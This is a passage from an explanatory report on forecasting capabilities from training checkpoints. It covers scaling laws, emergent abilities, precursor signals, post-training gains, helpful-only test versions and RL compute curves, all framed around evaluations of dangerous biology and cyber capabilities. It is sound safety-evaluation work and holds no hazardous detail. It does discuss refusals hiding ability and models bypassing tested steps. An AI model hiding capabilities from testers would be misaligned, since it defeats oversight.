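Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step amplifying any error in the first, as the invented run illustrates. They also found that a close fit to the smaller models did not guarantee a good forecast. On ARC Challenge, the two-step S-curve fitted those models better than one of the direct formulas did, but it extrapolated worse. That direct formula, which allows the trend to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points across all 12 benchmarks, although it was more accurate than the simple law on six of them. There is no obvious way to know beforehand which curve will suit a new test.

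The choice matters in the invented run too. A direct law that passes through the scores of 1% and 7% predicts 21% at 20 trillion tokens, compared with 25% from the S-curve. The comparison is rough because the law assumes a constant number of tokens per parameter, and that number keeps growing in a single run. Krajewski and colleagues give a second formula for this case:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D have the same meaning as in the loss law, so within one run the negative logarithm of the score follows the same kind of curve as the loss. On models not used in the fit, the formula's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points.

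These results come from completed pretraining runs, so a developer in the middle of a run would still need cooled branches. The paper also does not test whether the law still holds after post-training. The law depends on the data as well. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions still followed smooth trends, but scores on coding and mathematics stayed at chance, so a forecast from compute alone would have been badly wrong for those tests.

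Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied a harder kind of test, in which the model must write out a solution instead of choosing one. They used several checkpoints from each of eight models in the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Every checkpoint attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. The score was "pass-at-k", the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

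Repeated attempts make weak abilities easier to detect. A checkpoint that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. This helps a forecaster whose early checkpoints nearly always fail, but it requires an automatic way to check thousands of answers. The forecast is then about success at least once in many attempts, not success on a single attempt. An attacker who can easily test each answer may benefit from a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, but one who can't tell good instructions from bad ones benefits much less.

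Schaeffer and colleagues then tested how well checkpoints trained with less compute could predict the one trained with the most, the largest model at the end of its training. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of this target's compute. For one attempt or 100 attempts per problem, the error settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 25%, that means a forecast between about 22% and 29%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute. Separating compute into parameters and tokens gave a closer fit to the models trained with less compute but hardly improved the prediction for the target. Krajewski and colleagues found much the same with their two-step curves.

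Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The formula's constants stayed almost the same even when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. Its forecasts were no more accurate overall than those from compute, and a developer making a real forecast would also have to predict the probability that the final model will assign to the worked solutions. Still, the measure could be useful for dangerous capabilities, although the researchers did not test it on hazardous tasks. Checkpoints that never complete a hacking exercise all score zero, but the probability they assign to an expert's solution can rise measurably during training, long before the first success.

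### Extrapolating the run's own scores

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how scores develop during training, instead of starting with a formula as the methods above do. They gave it the score histories of 144 open training runs on 66 ordinary tasks. The runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to one billion parameters, and 24 sets of training data. NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to each of about 256,000 words in a sample of text. It then predicts a range of likely scores for any later point in the run.

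Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs with new random seeds, on runs with unfamiliar training data, and on models of up to 12 billion parameters from other families. NeuNeu's mean error over the remaining 80% of each run was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic laws, which convert average loss to a score, were off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. The logistic laws' error was about four times as large on models from other families as on familiar ones. Withholding 13 of the tasks from NeuNeu's training did not increase its error on them.

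Each method had information that the other lacked. The logistic laws used the run's actual future loss, but they were fitted to other models' runs and ignored the early scores of the run being predicted. NeuNeu used those scores. A version of NeuNeu without any loss data achieved about 90% of the full version's improvement over the logistic laws, which suggests that the run's own early scores were the most useful input. A developer could also fit an S-curve to those scores, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

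Whether an error of two points is small also depends on how much the scores vary. For ten of the benchmarks, Hu and colleagues report the error from always predicting the average score of the earlier runs, which ranged from 2.4 to 8.8 points. NeuNeu did far better on some of them. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, its error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the average. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the average.

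NeuNeu also has the advantage for safety work of estimating its own uncertainty. The band from its 10th to its 90th percentile should contain 80% of later scores, and it contained 77.6%. That is close, but more than one score in five fell outside the band. Like the error measure that Choshen and colleagues used, the coverage figure does not show whether the actual scores were higher or lower than predicted. Hu and colleagues also tested only on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and they warn that performance may develop differently on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

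The published forecasts reach very different distances:

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 1,000-fold | Python problems, without the 15 hardest | Accurate for most groups, too high for the easiest |
| Llama 3 | About 3,800-fold | ARC Challenge | Slightly too low |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | About 100-fold | School mathematics | Error of about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate |
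| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7-fold | 12 benchmarks | Average error of 1.5 to 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 5-fold | 66 tasks with fixed answers | Average error of 2.0 points |

A developer halfway through pretraining only has to forecast across a doubling of compute, which is well within the range of all these methods. The bigger worry is that dangerous capability tests differ from the tests these methods have been tried on. None of these forecasts covered a task in which a model works for hours with software tools, or one where every checkpoint so far has scored zero. Direct laws and NeuNeu have little to offer when all past scores are zero, because they work from those scores. A two-step forecast can still combine the run's smooth loss curve with the scores of stronger earlier models. But it assumes that the new model will follow the earlier models' curve from loss to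 score, and some capabilities may appear too abruptly for any smooth curve to be reliable.

### Hazard scores from the checkpoints of open models

Outsiders could in principle test these methods on hazardous knowledge, because open models are released with their weights and sometimes their checkpoints. The most convenient test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which experts wrote on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts asked about related or preliminary knowledge and removed sensitive material.

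O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used the biology questions to study whether removing hazardous text from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. For comparison they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered data. It went through 500 billion tokens of web text and then an "annealing" stage of 50 billion tokens, half of them from scientific papers, exercises in following instructions and other specialised sources. The model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, from the non-profit research group that led the work, gives its scores at the end of each stage:

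| Test | After pretraining | After annealing |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 38.25% | 42.97% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.80% | 44.92% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 63.03% | 47.08% |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version. The final model scored 18 points higher, and more than a quarter of that margin came from the last 9% of training tokens. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would probably have missed much of the gain, as with the software repair scores that Qin and colleagues tracked.

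The model probably did not learn much hazardous biology in that stage, though. A second version of the test measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and this score barely moved. The annealing data included many question-and-answer exercises, so the model may mainly have become better at multiple-choice tests. Results from models trained on strictly filtered data in both stages also suggest this. Their multiple-choice score rose from 33.29% to 35.37% during annealing, while their score on the second version fell slightly. However, with 868 multiple-choice questions, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

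O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice biology questions. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, almost a third of the total. A developer who tracked the original test across checkpoints might have seen the score rise steadily as the model learned to exploit such clues, and a scaling law would have fitted the rise well. The researchers also point out that the questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

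Two points from one run are too few to test a forecasting method. Nobody seems to have published a longer series of biology, chemistry or cyber hazard scores across the checkpoints of an open model. Researchers could produce one from the 101 pretraining checkpoints and 11 annealing checkpoints that EleutherAI has released. They could score the first half on both versions of the biology test, register a forecast for the rest, and check whether the errors resemble those on ordinary benchmarks. For cyber capabilities, multiple-choice questions would be a weak substitute for hacking exercises, but a model of this size without post-training would probably fail nearly all the exercises.

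## Why can a capability appear without warning between checkpoints?

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly during training, so a team that finds no dangerous capability at one checkpoint could find one at the next. Researchers disagree about how often these jumps reflect a sudden change in the model and how often they result from the scoring method. Nearly all their evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks or artificial tasks, not from dangerous capability evaluations.

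### Two accounts of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. The definition compares models of different sizes, but the same worry applies to checkpoints, since each has had more training than the one before.

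Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly come from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady progress on the parts. For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each step independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p^20.

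| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% turns a model that almost always fails the whole task into one that succeeds more than a third of the time. The early part of this rise is easy to miss because a short test may record no successes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation by having models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, which gives partial credit, and the improvement became smooth. They also kept the strict scoring but added more test problems, and found that even the smallest model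 did better than chance.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Both scores are common, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the scoring caused the jumps. But they also rescored LaMDA, a Google model, on multiple-choice tasks where its performance had jumped, using a score that took account of the probability it gave each option. The jumps disappeared.

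Partial credit may give a safety team something to measure before the jump. The jump can still be dangerous, because an attack that needs 20 steps achieves nothing until all 20 work. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure of most practical interest may itself be all-or-nothing. Partial credit can warn that a capability is approaching, but the developer still has to work out when the model will start to complete the whole task.

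### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Some jumps still appear when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports three scores for intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese: accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues used a score based on probabilities and saw a similar jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

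These results do not quite refute the scoring explanation, because a continuous score can still lose information. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces this loss on multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write, had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the share further, and using the Brier score instead, which is continuous, recovered almost none of the loss.

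The wrong options are again the cause. Averaging over many questions does not help, because shifts of probability among the wrong options don't cancel out. A tester should therefore also record the log-probability of the correct answer before comparing it with the other options. This can show that the model is learning, but not when the correct answer will become more likely than the wrong ones.

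*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about checkpoints. It studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained from ten random seeds. After the first steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the 143,000-step run. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

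Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smallest never did. The timing also varied with the seed, so a developer can't count on an ability appearing at the same point in a run as in an earlier, nearly identical one.

Baherwani and colleagues also found what had changed inside the models. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that the model had learned something new and that the jump was not only an effect of scoring.

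However, each task was a single example with a one-token answer. A benchmark averages over many examples that a model may learn at different times, so its score can rise smoothly even if performance on each example jumps. The researchers also plotted the probability rather than its logarithm, so a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% would look almost flat. The experiment shows that small models can learn abruptly, but not how often this produces an abrupt change in a complex ability.

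Recent reviews take a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also accepts that the choice of score explains only some of the reported cases. A safety team can't know in advance whether finer scores will show a new dangerous capability developing gradually, so it has reason to use them without relying on them to catch every case.

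### Searching for rare successes

If a checkpoint succeeds very rarely, a tester can let it try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each problem until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate as successes divided by attempts.

The team trained two series of models on different data. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion, which used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest of those. For the forecasts below, they fitted a separate curve to each problem. Date Understanding asks questions about calendar dates, and Emoji Movie asks which film a row of emojis represents.

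| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first forecast was almost exact, but the last was about 19% too high. Even so, a forecast of 0.3% for a true rate of 0.26% is useful when a conventional test would probably have shown only zeros. Fitting each problem separately was more accurate on HumanEval, where a single curve for the whole test predicted 6.55% for the first series. The single curve was more accurate on Emoji Movie.

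The method did not make performance on every task predictable. Hu, Liu and colleagues looked at how fast success grew with model size on eight further tasks, in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, growth accelerated beyond the usual scaling law, so a law fitted to the smaller models would have given forecasts that were too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit.

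A chain of steps can't explain this acceleration. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the usual law, success on the whole task grows no faster than the law allows, because the hardest steps increasingly limit it. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that starts slowly but improves faster eventually takes over. This explanation fits their curves, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

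Repeated sampling also requires many more attempts as reliability falls. In the 20-step example, a model with 80% reliability per step needs 87 attempts on average for one success. At 70% it needs about 1,250, and at 50% more than a million. Running that many attempts is feasible for short programs that a computer can check, but not for a hacking exercise that takes hours. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests either, since a model can often succeed by guessing.

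### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Snell and colleagues found a way to get a signal from checkpoints that perform no better than chance. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than it would with only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, success comes earlier still. They used this pattern to predict when an ability would appear without fine-tuning:

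1. Fine-tune several checkpoints on the task, using different amounts of data.
2. For each amount of data, estimate the pretraining loss at which the score first rises above chance.
3. Fit a formula to how this loss changes with the amount of data.
4. Extrapolate the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family, with four ordinary benchmarks. Checkpoints of the three-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on all four when given only a few examples, while the larger models eventually did better. Using only the smaller model's checkpoints, they predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which the ability would appear on each benchmark.

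Leaving out the later checkpoints tested how far ahead the method could predict. It could predict an ability that appeared with 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast failed, although others made with both less and more compute succeeded.

A developer halfway through pretraining needs to forecast ahead by a factor of about two, which seems feasible. But an error of 0.1 is large late in a run. In the invented run, the loss falls by only 0.063 between 5 and 20 trillion tokens, so a forecast could count as successful here and still be wrong about whether the ability appears before training ends. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1, but a safety team would need a stricter standard.

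Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the coding benchmark APPS, on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because the largest Llama 2 model has only 70 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, often a few hundred. For a dangerous capability, somebody would have to write worked examples of hazardous tasks and keep both the examples and the fine-tuned models secure. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for agents that have to combine many skills, as they would in many cyberattacks.

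### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

Even a well-measured score may not follow a trend that a forecaster can extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 ordinary tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. After a simple mathematical transformation of the loss, performance closely followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%).

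The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, performance got worse as the loss improved. On others, it changed direction, was too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve. A forecaster can still fit an S-curve to these if the checkpoints reach beyond its flat lower part. The 39% therefore measures how often a simple straight-line method works, and other methods might do better.

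Performance on the same task can also follow a different pattern in another set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second group on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in the other group's. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, the second group's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. A developer who looks at only a few neighbouring checkpoints could miss a trend for the same reason.

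A developer who follows a single run avoids some of these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capability, even if they differ in size and design, as long as the pretraining data do not change. Successive checkpoints are also tested in the same format. But this advantage ends when the developer changes the data mixture, usually late in the run.

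Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. A safety team could do this by running each of its tests on an earlier model's checkpoints and seeing whether scores from the first half predict the rest.

### Will a harmless precursor appear first?

Developers can also look for precursors, which are less harmful abilities that they expect a model to gain before a dangerous one. If they see a precursor, they would stop training or prepare stronger safeguards, and otherwise they would carry on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers can't at present rigorously justify two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that the precursor is necessary for the dangerous capability. If it isn't, a model could gain that capability without the precursor. The second is that the gap in compute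 between the two is large enough for testers to notice the precursor in time.

Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes two ways the warning could fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so the model gains both abilities between one test and the next. More frequent testing would help. Or the two abilities may appear at the same moment, perhaps because both depend on a third, in which case no testing schedule would give a warning.

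Scores can also rise suddenly when people find a better way to use the same model. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of vulnerabilities of a common type on CyberSecEval 2, a test of cyber capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart recount that a new software set-up, Project Naptime, raised this to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Such an improvement could raise the precursor and the dangerous capability together.

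Barnett and Thiergart concede that some orderings are likely, for example that a model will manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) gives this idea more support. It compared models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that they learned a set of test skills in a fairly consistent order, even when their training data differed. The researchers propose using the order to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. If the order is stable, a missing precursor is stronger evidence that the later skill has not yet appeared, but a developer still can't tell from the order how much training separates one skill from the next.

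Researchers can sometimes find a change inside the model that precedes a new capability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. An attention head that looks at the previous token formed first in each model, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns. The median warning time was about 15% of the training run. But when Howe used an artificial language in which this head was useful for another purpose, it also formed in all ten models that could not learn the ability, giving a false alarm each time. A stricter signal that combined several conditions gave no false alarms. However, Howe knew which mechanism to look for, and nobody understands how a large model plans a cyberattack in comparable detail.

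The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers can often measure the steps of a dangerous task separately instead of guessing at precursors. If an intrusion requires finding a weakness, exploiting it and moving to another machine, each of these can be tested on its own. Suppose testers try every step of the 20-step task 100 times, starting each trial as if the earlier steps had succeeded. If all the steps are equally long, this takes about as much work as 100 full attempts. At 80% reliability per step, there is a 31% chance that 100 full attempts would all fail. With the separate trials, testers could typically put the chance of completing the task between about 0.7% and 1.8%, and they would see the reliability rising long before full successes became common.

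Scoring each step separately also helps when a model learns one step abruptly. Suppose a model completes each of 19 steps with 99% reliability but can never do the 20th and last, so it always fails the task. If it then learns the last step to 95% reliability between two checkpoints, its success rate jumps from zero to 78%. A developer couldn't have predicted from the step scores when this would happen, but could have seen that only one step was missing. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might even acquire a missing component from information in its prompt, without more training. Developers should therefore treat a model that lacks only one step as close to the capability, whatever its overall score.

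But multiplying the step scores can badly underestimate the danger, because it assumes that failures are independent. If the model fails on the same difficult 20% of targets at every step, it completes the whole task on the other 80%, rather than about 1%. It may also find a route that skips the steps the testers chose, which is a form of Barnett and Thiergart's objection to precursors. A model that notices its mistakes can also try again. With one independent retry after each failure, 80% reliability per step becomes 96%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from about 1% to 44%. A model could learn to notice mistakes and retry late in training without getting better at any step on a single attempt, so testers need to run some attempts at the whole task, with retries allowed, alongside the separate trials.

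## How much can post-training add after a checkpoint is tested?

A base checkpoint usually scores below the final model, even on tasks it already has most of the knowledge for. Suppose a test asks the model to find a password on a practice server. A base checkpoint may respond to the instructions by writing more instructions, or make up the server's reply instead of issuing a command and waiting. If it issues valid commands, it may reason for only a few lines, because its training text rarely includes every wrong turn people take while solving a long problem. Testers call it under-elicitation when a test misses abilities that the model has.

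A developer can partly make up for the shortfall by briefly post-training the checkpoint, removing its refusals, giving it tools and more computation, or adding an estimated gain to its score. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from ordinary benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and coding.

### Provisional post-training

In provisional post-training, the developer puts each checkpoint through a small version of the planned programme before testing it:

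1. Run a cooldown on a branch from the checkpoint.
2. Fine-tune the branch on examples of following instructions, using tools and reasoning at length.
3. Run a short period of reinforcement learning.
4. Test the result, then repeat the same steps with later checkpoints.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, although they wanted to work out how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text, and made cooled copies at 14 points from 10 billion tokens onwards. They then gave every copy the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Copies with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher afterwards, and those with more pretraining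 also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

The team found the same pattern in a larger set of experiments with small models trained on human chess games and then on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, ranking the models by pretraining loss or by score gave almost the same order, and the match improved with more reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, the score followed the loss less closely. This is a reason to include some reinforcement learning in the provisional programme, since it may make the curve through the checkpoints easier to extend.

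Shen and colleagues summarise their results in one formula:

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C₀)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts the pretraining loss L into the score at C₀, and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C. The value of g is larger for models with more pretraining data and, to a lesser extent, for larger models.

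A developer who measures the gain on an early checkpoint will therefore tend to underestimate the gain on the finished base model. Suppose the finished base model would score 28% after the provisional programme, and the real programme uses 100 times as much reinforcement learning. If the developer measured a gain of 5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning on an early checkpoint, the forecast is 28 + 2 × 5 = 38%. If the finished base model gains 8 points per tenfold increase, it will reach 44%.

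The formula could correct for this, but it hasn't yet been tested well enough to rely on for a frontier model. Shen and colleagues checked it by predicting each run from the others. This is easier than predicting the last checkpoint from earlier ones, because the other runs usually include both stronger and weaker models. They also warn that the pattern holds only locally and breaks down as a model nears a benchmark's maximum score.

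### Versions that do not refuse

Developers train most released models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in a capability test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends also testing a version without safety measures, which should answer every request it can. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so normal training may not produce such a version. They then have to create a "helpful-only" model for the test.

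If testers remove only some of a model's refusals, its score can understate its ability. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports on models from 2024 and found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it still refused. Meta had described some cyber tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Practice may have changed since then. Remaining refusals also affect comparisons between checkpoints. If later checkpoints refuse much more often than early ones, the score can fall while the underlying ability rises.

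A helpful-only model also has to be as capable as the version for release. If a developer removed refusals with a quick fine-tuning run but left out most of the training in tool use, the tests would still understate the danger. Bowen and colleagues specify that the unrestricted version should be at least as capable on uncontroversial tasks, so a developer can compare the two versions on ordinary coding problems before trusting the results on hazardous ones.

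### Tools and more attempts

The final model may have a web browser, a code interpreter and a large reasoning budget, so the checkpoint needs the same tools and a similar budget. But a base checkpoint may not use that budget well, so letting it try each task many times is often a better use of the extra computation.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, training raised the score on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases, reinforcement learning had mostly made occasional successes more reliable, so a tester could have seen many of the abilities beforehand by sampling the base model repeatedly.

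But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, one model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues also found that, on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely. A checkpoint's results over many attempts therefore do not set an upper limit on what the final model will do on the hardest tasks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

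### Extrapolating progress within reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning has begun, the developer can project its outcome from the run's own scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve for this purpose, based on experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor). During training, they regularly tested each model on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of the training set, and fitted

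R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid and B together describe the efficiency of the run, or how soon it gets close to its ceiling.

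Khatri and colleagues mainly tested the curve on a run with an eight-billion-parameter model. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest 1,500, the curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% for the pass rate. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. For a larger model, they extended the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and it again agreed well with the results. The small spread in fitted ceilings across three repeats of a smaller run suggests a margin of error of two percentage points.

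This accuracy is less impressive because little improvement was left to predict. According to the fitted constants, the eight-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so its pass rate can't have risen by more than about three points in between. For the larger model, the extrapolation covered the rise from 90% of the gain to 98%, which is at most six points. The tests show that fitting the curve can reveal a plateau that has already begun to form.

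It is much harder to predict the ceiling from the early part of a run. Suppose an invented run starts at a pass rate of 20%. Curves with ceilings of 60% and 80% can agree exactly on the first two measurements and still end far apart:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a 60% ceiling | Curve with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 22% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 26% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 42% |
| 20,000 | 52% | 61% |
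| 40,000 | 57% | 73% |

Most of Shen and colleagues' runs ended before the curve flattened, so they gave up on estimating the ceiling and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's output probabilities with greater numerical precision, the ceiling of an early recipe rose from 52% to 61%. In their final recipe, a larger limit on answer length slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. A developer who makes such a change partway through training has to fit a new curve. Some recipes also broke down during long runs. One widely used method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers exceeded the length limit. A forecast made before the breakdown would have been too high for that run, but it might not have been too high for the final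 model if the developer then fixed the problem.

### Do the curves work for other tasks and for agents?

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on problems similar to those used in training. Developers could rarely do the same for dangerous capabilities, because few would train a model directly on hazardous tasks. They have to forecast how training on mathematics, software and other ordinary work will affect, for example, the model's ability to attack a network.

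Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics benchmarks and average scores but were less reliable for coding and planning.

The saturating curve and the straight line fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so a forecaster at that point could not have told from the fit which to use. After that, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other copy began to level off as the saturating curve predicted. Averages also hid opposite changes on individual tasks. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to a model from another family, its scores on many other tasks moved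 in the opposite direction from the first model's. A forecaster can therefore infer little about hacking or biology from a steadily rising mathematics score alone.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, describes a way to test the projected model directly. The method takes the scores that two successive checkpoints give to each possible next token and extends the change between them in a straight line. The result can answer questions as if it were a later checkpoint, so a safety team could in principle run a dangerous capability test on it. On four mathematics and coding benchmarks, it averaged 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for a model that had gone through the later training. A slightly high forecast is safer than a low one, but the same may not happen on hazardous tasks.

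Agents are harder to forecast because they learn from whole environments, such as a code repository or a website with its own tools. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, trained on software repair, web browsing, app use, and mathematics with a code interpreter. Two runs with the same compute and number of tokens ended 14 percentage points apart, only because the researchers had divided the data differently between environments, tasks and repeated attempts.

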